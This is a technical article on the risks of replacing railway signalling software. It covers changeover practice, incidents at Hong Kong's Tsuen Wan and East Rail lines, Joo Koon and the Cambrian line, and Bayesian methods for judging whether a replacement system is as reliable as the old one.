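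Two of his supporting arguments are less convincing. He favours combining small changes in one closure, because when risks share the same remedies, the combined risk is less than the sum of the separate risks. Suppose two changes each have a 10% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 19%, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If they are linked so that both fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails drops to 15%. But the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 5%, and the same engineers may have to fix both before the morning service.

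London's experience suggests that risk can remain after a stage is complete, although Terry also writes that it has passed by then. TfL found two software problems in sections that were already live, and fixing them in August 2023 took time away from work on the software for later sections.

### Testing beside a running railway

Engineers can do a lot before they touch the line. In London they tested software off site first to avoid wasting line closures. TfL had also learned from the failed Bombardier contract to check a supplier's product in use, so it visited Hyderabad, where the metro was running trials of a related system.

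The new system can then go into shadow operation. It receives live reports from trains and track sensors and calculates commands, but the old system keeps control. Engineers compare the outputs of the two systems. A difference can mean that the new system is wrong, that the old one is wrong, or that the designers intended the change. Moving-block CBTC will often let a train go further than fixed blocks would, so engineers can't require the outputs to match. They can check that the new system never permits a train to enter track that the old sensors show as occupied by another train, and examine each exception by hand.

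Shadow operation works well for train positions and requested routes, but less well for driving. If the new system orders a train to brake and the old one does not, the train carries on. From then on, the new system receives data from a situation it would have prevented. The comparison also covers only events that occur, and a quiet month may include no failed points or computer restarts. The connection needs its own safety check, because a fault in the new equipment must not disturb the system running the trains.

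Engineers have to give the new system control to see how trains respond, and they usually do this at night. If switching over takes 45 minutes, and restoring and checking the old system takes an hour, a four-hour gap in the service leaves 2 hours and 15 minutes for testing. At that rate, a programme of 200 test hours would need about 89 nights. Switching back every morning also creates opportunities for mistakes, although it gives staff practice in returning to the old system.

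Some tests need longer closures. TfL's 2015 plan allowed for 70 weekend closures on parts of the lines. During one closure, in November 2023, engineers tested the link between the control systems of the Metropolitan and Jubilee lines, which share Neasden depot.

The railway should write its acceptance criteria before testing starts, while nobody is under pressure to open the line. Some criteria have to be absolute, for example that every known dangerous fault has a safeguard, that the track data matches the track, and that the railway has answered the assessor's objections. The criterion for reliability can be numerical. If the railway will accept one train-stopping failure a week, three weeks without any would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. No trial can last long enough to show that dangerous failures are rare enough, so even a trial with no failures is poor evidence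 of safety.

### The cutover and the way back

A typical weekend cutover might run as follows:

1. Staff stop the service and confirm where every train is.
2. Engineers disconnect the old system from the points and signals, connect the new one, and check that each command moves the right equipment.
3. Test trains run through every route, including the boundaries and some deliberate failures.
4. At a time fixed in advance, the person in charge decides whether to open with the new system or restore the old one.
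5. If the new system opens, extra staff watch the first days of service, perhaps at reduced speed.

The decision in step 4 has to come early enough to leave time to restore the old system. If that takes ten hours and trains start at 5 a.m. on Monday, the deadline is 7 p.m. on Sunday, even if engineers believe they are one hour from a solution.

These steps are harder when neighbouring lines keep running. Hitachi Rail's project director told Railway Gazette that the Neasden stage required "live system switching" and real-time synchronisation of data.

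A railway can return to its old control system only while that system is complete and staff still know how to run it. London's Docklands Light Railway is an example involving trains rather than signalling. Roberts reports that it withdrew its new trains in November 2025 after a stopping incident at Canning Town, and that it was still preparing to reintroduce them in July 2026. The railway could manage without them because they had only just begun to enter service. A metro that had to withdraw new signalling after scrapping the old would have to close or run far fewer trains.

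### Paris Line 1: driverless trains among driven ones

The Paris operator, RATP, removed the drivers from Line 1, a busy line that opened in 1900, without closing it. Before the change, the line had ATO with a driver in the cab. RATP first installed platform doors at all 25 stations while driven trains continued to serve them. It did most of this work at night.

The first driverless trains carried passengers on Line 1 in November 2011, running among trains that still had drivers. The control system had to keep the driverless trains clear of the others, which it could not command in the same way. RATP then brought in more new trains and moved the old ones to Line 4, and by the end of 2012 every train on Line 1 was driverless. RATP had planned to shorten the minimum gap between trains from 105 seconds to 85, which would raise the theoretical maximum from about 34 trains an hour to 42. During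 the long transport strike of December 2019, Line 1 was one of the few metro lines to keep a normal service.

The mixed service on Line 1 lasted about 13 months, whereas London has been running old and new signalling side by side since 2019. Most of the difference is probably due to the track layout. Line 1 has no branches and shares its route with no other line, so RATP could control which trains entered it. London's four lines share tracks with one another, with two other Underground lines and with main-line trains. RATP also replaced the trains as it converted the line, so it did not have to fit driverless equipment to old ones.

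### Is it safer to replace or to keep?

A rough calculation can compare the temporary danger of a changeover with the yearly danger of an old system. All the figures here are invented. Suppose the old system fails 50 times a year in a way that forces staff to move trains on spoken orders, and one such failure in 500,000 leads to a fatal accident. The yearly risk is

50 ÷ 500,000 = 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000

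If the new system fails half as often as the old one and is otherwise just as safe, it reduces the expected number of fatal accidents by 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Over 30 years that comes to 1.5 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 670. The railway changes over in ten stages, each with some chance of causing a fatal accident.

| Chance of a fatal accident per stage | Risk added by ten stages | Risk saved over 30 years | Safer choice |
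|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 670 | Keep |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 670 | Replace |

The break-even point is a chance of a fatal accident of about 1 in 6,700 per stage. If the old system failed 100 times a year instead of 50, it would be about 1 in 2,200, and both answers in the table would stay the same. The decision depends on the danger of each stage, which is unknown. A railway can count its yearly failures, but it would need about 20,000 stages without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 6,700, and London planned 15.

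If parts are running out and the railway will have to replace the system eventually, it faces the danger of the changeover whether it acts now or later. Waiting five years adds only the extra risk of running the old system for longer, which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. If each stage of the changeover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident, waiting is safer as long as it makes the stages at least 2.5% less dangerous, perhaps because other railways find the new system's faults first. But if the engineers who understand the old system retire in those five years, the stages may become more dangerous, in which case replacing it at once would have been safer.

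## What has gone wrong when train control software was replaced?

Nobody can reliably estimate how dangerous a changeover is, but investigators have explained in detail how several went wrong. The best documented case is Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line, where two empty trains collided at a crossover on 18 March 2019 during a night drill with the new signalling. A backup computer had taken control without the data it needed to keep one of the trains out of the crossover.

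### The drill at Central station

In 2015, MTR Corporation, which runs Hong Kong's metro, awarded a joint venture of Alstom and Thales a HK$3.3 billion contract to replace the signalling on seven lines with CBTC. Thales supplied the CBTC technology. The joint venture began testing on the Tsuen Wan line at night in late 2016 and had largely finished by February 2019. MTR then started drills so that staff could practise dealing with failed points, power cuts and stranded trains before passengers used the system.

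Hong Kong's rail safety regulator is the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD). According to EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), the ninth drill used 34 trains to simulate the failure of two control computers in the rush hour. MTR's own investigation panel timed the events of that night, in a report included in the Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019):

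- **About 2:34 a.m.** Staff switched off the two main computers, one after the other, and a third took over. As the designers intended, it cancelled every route and all the trains stopped. Controllers then had to restart the trains one at a time.
- **2:41:32.** A controller told a train at Central's platform 2 to depart, and the computer set its route over the crossover towards Admiralty, the next station.
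- **2:43:53.** The controller lifted the fixed order in which trains use Central's platforms, so that a train waiting outside could enter the empty platform 1.
- **2:44:01.** The computer gave the waiting train a route over the same crossover, and both trains set off automatically.

The driver of the incoming train saw the departing train and pressed the emergency stop too late to prevent a collision. The incoming train was moving at 19 km/h and the departing one at 31 km/h when they hit. The collision damaged three cars of the departing train and derailed two bogies, the frames that hold the wheels, on the incoming one. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. Tsang reported in *MTR Corp blames Thales for crash that closed section of Tsuen Wan* that the section between Central and Admiralty stayed shut for two days.

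The controllers had done nothing wrong. The conflicting route came only eight seconds after the last command, and the train protection system was meant to prevent such a route.

### Why the third computer lacked the data

CBTC systems usually have two control computers for each section of line. Computer A runs the trains, and computer B keeps an identical copy of A's data so that it can take over immediately. MTR's contract also required a computer C, because the company had set strict targets for keeping the line running. The contractor put C in a different station with its own power supply.

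Rough numbers show what a third computer is good for. Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours and takes four hours to repair. If A and B fail independently, the rate at which both are out of action is

2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 4 = 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

or once in about 1,400 years. A third computer adds very little against failures like these. It is worth having only if A and B can fail for the same reason, for example because A has passed corrupted data to B. But if C receives the same data, it will fail too.

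The designers therefore deliberately left six kinds of route data out of the updates that A sent to C every 100 milliseconds. One of these concerned "conflict zones", places such as crossovers that only one train may enter at a time. After taking over, C was meant to rebuild this data by combining fresh reports from the trackside equipment with a permanent list of conflict zones in its own database.

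The reasoning was sound, but the protection was incomplete because all three computers ran the same software. A programming error that stopped A and B could also stop C.

In June 2017 the contractor found that the software did not follow this design and was copying everything to C. Programmers changed it in July, but because of a mistake in the change, the code that should have rebuilt the conflict zone data never ran. When C took control, it had no record that the crossover at Central was a conflict zone.

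A simplified rule, which is not the contractor's actual code, shows why this was so dangerous:

for every conflict zone on the list, the number of trains allowed in ≤ 1

If the crossover is missing from the list, the rule is satisfied no matter how many trains enter the crossover. A safer rule would open a route only if the computer has a record showing that the crossover is free. Under that rule, missing data would have stopped the trains.

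MTR's panel counted it as a separate error that the software let computer C take control without the conflict zone data. This was arguably worse than the coding mistake, because programmers will always make some coding mistakes. If the software had prevented C from starting without its safety data, this one would only have caused a delay.

### Why nobody found the fault

The fault stayed in the software for 20 months, mainly because of poor documentation. The design documents listed the data that A would not copy to C, but included only route requests, route authorisations and the limits on how far trains may travel, and left out the conflict zones. Verifiers and testers work from such documents, so nobody wrote a test to check that C had rebuilt the data.

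The contractor also relied on all three computers having the same software. It had already tested that software in simulations and did not repeat the tests on C. This would have been reasonable if C had had the same data too. Tests from October 2018 confirmed that C could take over and keep trains moving, but a computer that has lost its crossover protection can easily pass such a test.

EMSD found that neither the factory tests nor the tests on the line had fully checked conflicting routes after A and B both failed. IEEE 1474.4, a recommended practice for testing CBTC, calls for as much simulation as possible before equipment leaves the factory. The contractor's risk assessment did not fully cover C, although C was a new, non-standard part of the design.

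After the accident, investigators ran the same software on simulators at a Hong Kong station, at the contractor's local office and at its development centre in Toronto, and the simulated trains collided too. The contractor could therefore have found the fault in simulation by requesting two conflicting routes from C.

Extra checks between October 2018 and February 2019 also missed the error. An independent software audit was due in February but was late. EMSD thought the audit might have found the error, but its consultants were less sure. Their doubt seems justified, since auditors working from the same documents would have had little reason to look for the missing data.

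Felix Schmid, a professor of railway signalling who advised EMSD, pointed out that MTR was making two major changes at once by putting CBTC on a working railway and adding a third computer that the supplier's standard system did not have. He thought the people involved did not realise how critical this combination was.

The number of trains also drew criticism. MTR had originally planned this drill with four trains, and EMSD found that staff ran it with 34 without following any relevant drill procedure. MTR's panel replied that the contractor had lifted its limits on the number and spacing of trains in October 2018, and that any two trains could have collided. The extra trains did not cause the fault, but the panel accepted that they made a hidden fault more likely to appear. That would be useful in a simulator test, but it was dangerous in a drill with drivers on board.

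### What the safety assessor had warned

MTR had hired the consultancy Arthur D. Little as its independent safety assessor. On 19 October 2018, five months before the collision, the assessor told MTR that weaknesses in the contractor's safety assurance could lead to an unsafe incident. It became more specific on 6 February 2019, and repeated its concerns on 5 March:

- It did not believe that the system fully met recognised international standards.
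- It was very concerned about whether the contractor was following its own software development process.
- It did not think that this process was adequate for such a complex system. Many potential safety problems had come to light in the core software after the software had received its safety certificate, and the assessor considered the resulting chance of an unsafe incident unacceptably high.

MTR held several meetings about this with the contractor and the assessor in late February. It then postponed the opening by six months, to the end of 2019. This was the fourth postponement; the original date had been May 2018. The contractor promised a new software version for 24 May, and the drills continued with the old one.

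The new version might not have helped, because nobody knew about the conflict zone error and so no correction for it was planned. EMSD saw a slim chance that someone would have found the error while preparing or reviewing the new version, but its railway experts saw no evidence that anyone would have.

The assessor did not tell MTR to stop the drills, and had not been asked to judge them. Its job was to decide whether the system would be safe for passengers when the line opened, not whether the software was ready for tests with one train or with 34. MTR had also hired an independent reviewer to advise on risks to the working railway, but that job did not include the drills either. Both drivers were therefore relying on a safety check that MTR had left to the contractor.

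That check was poor. TPD System Asia, one of EMSD's consultants, found that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drills. It also considered the contractor's "independent" software assessment team not independent enough, because it came from another part of the same company. It blamed schedule and commercial pressure for the start of testing, and noted that MTR had not shared the assessor's latest findings with EMSD.

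Opinions differ on whether MTR should have stopped the drill. WSP, an engineering consultancy on MTR's panel, said it would have let the drill go ahead because the contractor had supplied the necessary safety documents. Roderick Smith, an expert who advised EMSD, noted that nobody had clearly told those in charge that further testing carried an unacceptable risk. EMSD concluded that MTR should have avoided relying too much on the contractor, given the importance of the project and its unusual design.

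EMSD has the better argument. No warning had identified this fault, but the assessor had questioned how the contractor made its software and how the contractor judged it safe. MTR then relied on safety documents from the same contractor. MTR could have kept training its staff while limiting the danger, for example by running the first full takeover by C in a simulator and then on the line with only a few slow trains.

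### Seven years to the opening

MTR suspended all train tests of the new signalling after the collision. It widened the assessor's remit to cover testing on the line, and the contractor replaced the software team. But correcting the software was about as complex as rewriting it, according to the Legislative Council's *Progress Update on Upgrading Signalling System for Railway Lines* (2021). The pandemic also disrupted work in the Toronto laboratory.

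In November 2022 MTR gave up on the rework. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) quotes its operations director as saying that the work was more complex than expected and would take longer. In a paper for legislators that month, MTR announced that it would instead use the contractor's standard product, which railways in Singapore, Malaysia and Canada already used. It dropped computer C and the plan to run old and new signalling at the same time, both of which had been reasons to modify the standard software. The software still needed some changes, for example to connect the system to Hong Kong's trains.

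The simpler system was tested on the line for 18 months from mid-2024, and every train ran at least 200 km under its control, according to 蔡's *港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統3.15啟用 料「磨合期」會現車門未對準幕門等小問題* (2026). MTR switched to the new system in a single night and began service with it on 15 March 2026, almost seven years after the collision. It kept the old system, in use since 1996, as a fallback. On the first day, some trains stopped slightly out of line with the platform doors and drivers had to move them by hand, according to RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026). Three more lines are due to follow by 2029.

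MTR wanted a third computer, C, to avoid disruption, but opened the line nearly eight years late without it. C contributed to the delay, as did problems the assessor found in the core software. A railway should consider the cost of proving a special feature safe before asking for it. If A and B fail together once in many years and C prevents a few hours of disruption each time, even a modest amount of extra safety work may cost more than C is worth.

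### Joo Koon: where the old signalling met the new

On 15 November 2017, during the morning rush, a train ran into the back of another at Joo Koon station in Singapore. The collision, at about 16 km/h, injured dozens of people.

An extension west of Joo Koon already had new CBTC, which Thales also supplied, while the rest of the line still used the old signalling, so trains had to work with both. The new system kept a protected zone around each train, which other trains could not enter. Singapore's Land Transport Authority traced the collision to the loss of this zone. On its way to Joo Koon, the train in front, which had a signalling fault, lost its zone when it passed trackside equipment that engineers had not yet modified to work with both systems. The train behind stopped at first, then moved forward again and hit it.

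This could have happened even if each system was safe on its own. The danger came from a combination that existed only during the changeover: a faulty train, two signalling systems and one piece of unmodified equipment. Neither tests of the new system on the extension nor decades of experience with the old one would have revealed it.

In response, the authority separated the two systems by not running trains between Joo Koon and the next station, Gul Circle, until the whole line changed to the new signalling in 2018. Passengers had to take a bus between the two stations, but this meant that no train crossed the boundary between the systems. A railway that is about to open such a boundary should ask whether it needs one. If it does, it should test the boundary with trains that already have faults.

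### The Cambrian line: a screen that showed the wrong thing

One evening in October 2017, more than six years after the Cambrian line began using its new signalling, the signalling computer restarted and lost the temporary speed restrictions. The signallers' screens still showed the restrictions as in force. The next day, a driver noticed that one was missing from the cab display.

The system's designer had expected signallers to catch such a failure by checking their screens. But the fault that RAIB identified also affected the screens, so they would have misled even a careful signaller.

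High Speed 1, the British line from London to the Channel Tunnel, handles restrictions better than the Cambrian line, although both use equipment from the same supplier. The railway described its system in a reply to the British rail regulator, which is included in a letter by Stewart (2020), *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*. On the Cambrian line, signallers entered restrictions at a separate terminal, and a server passed them to the computer that gives trains permission to move. On High Speed 1, the interlocking stores the restrictions. If the control screen restarts, it reads them back from the interlocking, so it shows what the safety system is enforcing. Staff can also set a restriction with a padlocked switch in equipment rooms about every 14 km, and the switch keeps its position when the power fails. This is the railway's own assessment, but the design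 is convincing because none of these steps depends on someone noticing an error.

The switches are less flexible because they typically offer only two speeds, so a restriction may be lower than necessary and delay trains. This is a minor drawback compared with a missing restriction, which can cause a derailment.

RAIB's investigation led to RIS-0745-CCS, the British standard for customers of safety software. The regulator was satisfied with this response and closed RAIB's recommendation in 2023. Stewart (2023) notes in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that the standard mostly collects practices that projects should already have been using.

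### East Rail: faults found before the opening

Hong Kong's East Rail line had three incidents during night tests of its new signalling in May 2020. On 23 May, the control-centre system that supervises trains went blank, and a driver passed a red signal. Two days later, the interlocking shut down. EMSD accepted MTR's finding that the incidents were unrelated and did not involve the safety of the system. Train protection kept working during both equipment failures, and all the trains were far enough apart. The driver had passed the red signal by mistake.

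MTR delayed the opening that September after tests showed that a train might follow the previous train's route at a junction and arrive at the wrong station, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong MTR's Sha Tin-Central rail project 'faces fresh six-month delay'*. It had planned to introduce the new signalling and the first six of its new nine-car trains on a Saturday, but called this off the day before.

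An investigation panel classed the misrouting of trains as a problem of reliability rather than safety. That is plausible, because a train sent to the wrong branch can still have a locked route and a safe distance from other trains. But staff had known about a software issue that could send trains the wrong way and had not investigated it thoroughly. The panel called this an error of judgement, according to the Hong Kong government's *Rail signal system report reviewed*. The government added that MTR should have reported the problem sooner, internally and to the authorities.

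MTR changed the software, and the government cleared the line to open on 6 February 2021, about five months late. Calling off the launch was embarrassing, but it was the right decision, because nobody can be sure that a routing fault will only cause delays until someone has investigated it.

### Comparing the faults

| | Tsuen Wan | Joo Koon | Cambrian | East Rail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Conflict zones | Protected zone around a train | Speed restrictions | None known; a train could follow the previous train's route |
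| Incompatible versions | No | Yes, old and new signalling | No | None known |
| Misleading display | Not a cause | Not a known cause | Yes | Not a known cause |
| Untested mode | Takeover by the third computer | Faulty train passing unmodified equipment | Restart that failed to reload data | Not clear; tests did find the fault |
| Ignored warning | Assessor's concerns unresolved | None known | None known | Known software issue not fully investigated |
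| Result | Collision in a drill | Collision with passengers | Trains ran too fast | Opening delayed |

Missing data played a part in three of the four cases, and each time a computer treated the missing data as permission to proceed. The Tsuen Wan and Cambrian cases are especially similar because in both, a computer took control or restarted, failed to recover some of its safety data, and kept operating. Engineers can guard against this by making the computer check that it has loaded all the data it should have, and keep trains from moving if any is missing.

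They can also test every change of control. With three computers, control can pass from one to another in six ways. If the system has 20 protective functions, checking each one after each change takes 120 tests, which a simulator could probably run in a few days. Different combinations of trains and faults would add many more, but the basic 120 would have included tests of crossover protection after C took over.

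**Incompatible versions** are harder to test for, because engineers have to consider every mix of old and new equipment that a train might meet. If ten pieces of trackside equipment can each be modified or unmodified, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. It is easier to modify them all before any train depends on them, or to keep trains away from the boundary between old and new equipment.

**Misleading displays** make other faults worse because they keep staff from noticing them. A better display could have given signallers on the Cambrian line a whole night to find the error, but it would hardly have helped at Tsuen Wan because the controllers had so little time.

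**Ignored warnings** look more useful in hindsight than they may have been at the time. Assessors often find problems in large software projects, and nobody knows how many projects received similar warnings and then opened safely. This does not excuse MTR, because limiting a drill does far less harm than a collision. But such a warning is evidence that a project needs more checking, and weaker evidence that an accident is about to happen.

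All four cases involved conventional software, written by engineers rather than learned from data, so they provide no direct evidence of how often learned components fail.

These four cases do not give a failure rate for replacements in general. They are known because something went wrong and someone published an explanation, while successful replacements are rarely investigated. If they were the only failures in 40 replacements, the rate would be 10%, but in 400 it would be 1%. Suppliers also usually do not publish the faults they find in their own laboratories, so there are probably many more faults than reports, and most of them never reach a train.

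## Does the old system's good record count as evidence for the new one?

A railway that replaces its control system usually has decades of records from the old one. If the old system has a good record and there is reason to think the new one is better, that is some evidence that the new one is safe, but it falls well short of proof. In the worst case, the old record can show only that the new system is about as safe as the railway could prove the old one to be, which is not good enough for train protection and interlockings.

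### "Globally at least equivalent"

French law requires a similar comparison for metros and trams. Under a 2017 decree, anyone who builds or modifies such a system must keep overall safety for passengers, staff and third parties at least equivalent to the existing level. STRMTG, the state agency for the safety of guided transport, explains this rule in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). France introduced the principle for urban systems in 2003 and now also applies it to driverless road transport. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) covers those systems.

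The rule sets a standard for the new system, but it does not establish how safe the old one was or how sure a supplier must be that the new system is no worse.

### Turning the argument into numbers

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out what the argument supports when both of its premises are uncertain. It measures reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. For an interlocking, a demand could be a request for a route, and a failure could be allowing a route that conflicts with another. A probability of 0.001 means one failure in 1,000 requests on average.

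Nobody knows this probability exactly. In Bayesian inference, an assessor first states how likely each possible value is, then updates those beliefs as test results arrive. A run of successes makes the high values less likely. The first step is difficult because few assessors could justify a complete set of starting beliefs about one old system, let alone about two systems and the relation between them.

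Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then considers every complete set of starting beliefs that agrees with them, and reports the worst result. For a replacement, three numbers are enough:

- *p*, a limit on the old system's probability of failure
- *a*, the assessor's doubt that the old system meets this limit
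- *c*, the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one

Before any tests of the new system, the worst-case expected probability of failure is

1 − (c − a)(1 − p)

if *c* is greater than *a*, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Then *p* is 0.001, *a* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.9. The worst case divides the possibilities into three:

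- With probability 0.1, the new system is worse than the old one. The assessor has not said how much worse, so the calculation assumes that it fails every time.
- With probability 0.01, the old system misses its limit. The calculation assumes that both systems fail every time.
- With probability 0.89, the old system meets its limit and the new one is no worse. The calculation assumes that both fail exactly once in 1,000 demands.

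The total is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.001, or about 0.11, so on this evidence the new system could fail once in nine demands, even though its predecessor failed at most once in 1,000.

This is very pessimistic, since nobody expects a new interlocking to get every request wrong. But it shows that doubt about whether the new system is as good as the old one matters more than doubt about the old system itself. If the assessor were certain about the old system, the result would still be 0.10. If the assessor were certain that the new system was no worse, it would fall to 0.011. Decades of extra records from the old system would therefore lower the result less than a better comparison between the two.

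### What testing adds, and where it stops helping

A system that fails every time cannot pass any test, so even a few successes greatly improve the result. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the worst case after different numbers of failure-free demands, again with *p* at 0.001 and *a* at 0.01. The first row follows from the formula above.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
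|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

The worst case changes as the tests accumulate. After 1,000 successes, it is a system that fails about once in 500 demands, because such a system fails often enough to affect the result but still has a 13% chance of passing all the tests. The assessor now gives this possibility a weight of only about 4%, so the result is close to 0.001.

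Passing more tests cannot push the result below 0.001. The assessor said that the old system fails *at most* once in 1,000 demands and that the new system is *no worse*, so both could fail exactly once in 1,000. Tests can only shift belief among the possibilities that the assessor started with, and the worst set of starting beliefs consistent with those statements includes no failure probability below 0.001.

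The limit can make the old record look like a disadvantage. By the usual formula, 10,000 failure-free demands alone show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in about 3,300 demands. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a confidence limit and the other is an expected value. Still, an assessor who gets a worse answer from more evidence has left something out of their starting beliefs.

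### If the old system might be faultless

An assessor can get past the limit by having some confidence that the old system contains no faults at all. Suppose the assessor gives this a probability of 0.5 and keeps *c*, the confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, at 0.9. The probability that at least one of these claims is false is then at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. So there is a probability of at least 0.4 that both are true, in which case the new system is faultless too.

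Only a faultless system is certain to pass every test, so each success now raises the probability that the system is faultless. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the worst case falls to 0.000037, which is 1/27 of the old limit. With 95% confidence that the old system is faultless, the worst case falls to 0.0000061.

*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) argues that it can be easier to believe that software is perfect than that it has a failure rate of one in a billion. An assessor who claims a tiny failure rate is assuming that the software has faults that almost never cause a failure, while one who claims perfection is assuming that the design was simple enough for the engineers to get it right. A claim of perfection also covers any length of service. To be 99% sure of no failures in 100 demands, a system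 needs a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand, and for 10,000 demands it needs about 1 in a million. An assessor who is 99% sure that the system is perfect can be at least 99% sure that it will not fail, however many demands it faces.

A formal proof could justify some confidence that an interlocking has no faults, though the proof covers only the requirements that the engineers wrote down. Nothing could justify that confidence in a learned obstacle detector that misses 2% of obstacles. The old system's own record can't show that it is faultless, because a system with a very rare fault could also run for years without failing. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest looking at earlier products that the same developers built in the same way. If many of them have run for years without failing, the developers' methods probably produce faultless software fairly often.

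### Why the old system's figures are a risky starting point

An assessor with good records might assign a probability to every possible failure rate of the old system. Littlewood and colleagues show that using these probabilities as the starting point for the new system is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse.

For example, suppose an assessor thinks the old system is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 demands or once in 100. If the assessor starts with the same beliefs about the new system and it passes 1,000 tests, the assessor can practically rule out the higher failure rate, because a system that fails once in 100 demands would almost never pass them all. The expected probability of failure falls to about 0.0001.

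Now suppose that in the bad case the new system fails once in 1,000 demands, where the old one would have failed once in 100. This improvement makes the bad case harder to detect, because a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. Passing them therefore no longer rules out the bad case, and the expected probability of failure is 0.00036, more than three times the earlier figure.

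The effect grows with the number of tests. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's expected probability of failure is about 0.001 and *c* is 1. The middle column below shows the result of applying the standard updating formula to the old system's distribution, and the last column shows the paper's worst case.

| Failure-free demands | Old system's beliefs reused | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
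| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.00014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.000026 |

After 100,000 demands, the shortcut understates the worst case by a factor of three, assuming complete certainty that the new system is no worse than the old one (*c* = 1). With *c* at 0.9, the worst case would be 0.00011, or 13 times the shortcut's figure.

### What can support a claim of improvement?

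Engineers often describe a product as "proven in use". IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts such a record only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find this too strict. They accept that a small change can make software much less reliable, but consider it rare, so the old record should still count for something. How much depends on why anyone believes that the new situation is no worse. Several of their grounds would apply to a railway:

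| Ground for the claim | Railway example | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better development methods | The supplier now uses formal proof | Good methods sometimes give a poor product |
| Removal of known faults | A new version corrects a bug | The correction may add a fault |
| An added safety monitor | A second computer can also apply the brakes | The addition may interfere with the original |
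| Tests harder than service | Trials with unusually many failed sensors | Engineers may misjudge what is hard |
| Earlier use in harder conditions | The product comes from a busier metro | The new line may be hard in a different way |

The third ground is usually the strongest. If the monitor can only stop trains, and works as intended, the new system should fail dangerously only when the old one would have failed too. A completely new CBTC system has no such relation to the relay interlocking it replaces, so its supplier has to rely on weaker grounds.

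### When a longer record makes things worse

Salako and colleagues also found that a very long record can reduce confidence. In their example, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. It wants to be 95% confident that the car causes no more than one fatal accident in 100 million miles. It is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times better than this in each city, and 95% confident that the second city is no harder than the first. Without using the first city's record at all, the company would need 75.5 million miles in the second city without a fatal accident. With it, their formula gives these figures:

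| Miles without a fatal accident in the first city | Miles needed in the second |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Up to a point, a good record in the first city saves a lot of testing in the second. Beyond that point, each further mile makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect in the first city. But the company's stated beliefs allow for a car that is almost perfect there and still just misses the target in the second city. If the record is long enough, this becomes the leading explanation, and only more driving in the second city can rule it out.

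An assessor who wants to exclude that possibility has to say why and provide evidence, even though Salako and colleagues expect readers to find it absurd. It isn't absurd on a railway. An old interlocking may have had a perfect record because engineers spent 30 years fitting it to one track layout, and that work gives no reason to expect the same record from its successor.

### A thousand departures may not be a thousand tests

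All these calculations assume that each test is independent of the last. This is hard to believe for a metro, where trains leave the same platform every two minutes and run over the same points, repeating nearly the same test each time.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that test results are independent. In its model, a failure can make another failure on the next demand more or less likely. At one extreme, every result repeats the first, so a system that fails on one demand in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

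In the paper's examples, the assessor thinks there is only a 5% chance that test results tend to repeat. Worst-case confidence in the system rises with the first successes, peaks, and then falls towards zero as successes continue, because a very long run of them increasingly suggests that the tests are all alike. Allowing for the opposite possibility, that a failure makes the next one less likely, has no visible effect.

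This is a reason to vary the tests rather than run fewer of them. A night with failed points, a restart and a train in the wrong place provides more evidence than a month of ordinary departures, even though it places far fewer demands on the system.

### Failures during testing

Testing usually reveals at least one fault in a new control system. After correcting it, engineers may want to restart the count of successes from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, take a more cautious approach from earlier work by Littlewood and Wright. They keep the failure in the record and assume that the correction changed nothing.

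Their paper gives a general worst-case solution for a single system, with or without failures. It does not extend the replacement theorem, but it shows how much a failure can increase the evidence needed. Suppose a supplier wants a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will succeed. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with every failure probability equally likely requires 4,602 successes in a row, or 9,229 demands in total if one fails. One of the paper's worst-case versions, which uses only three broad ranges from those starting beliefs, requires 46,861 demands with no failures and 52,320 with one.

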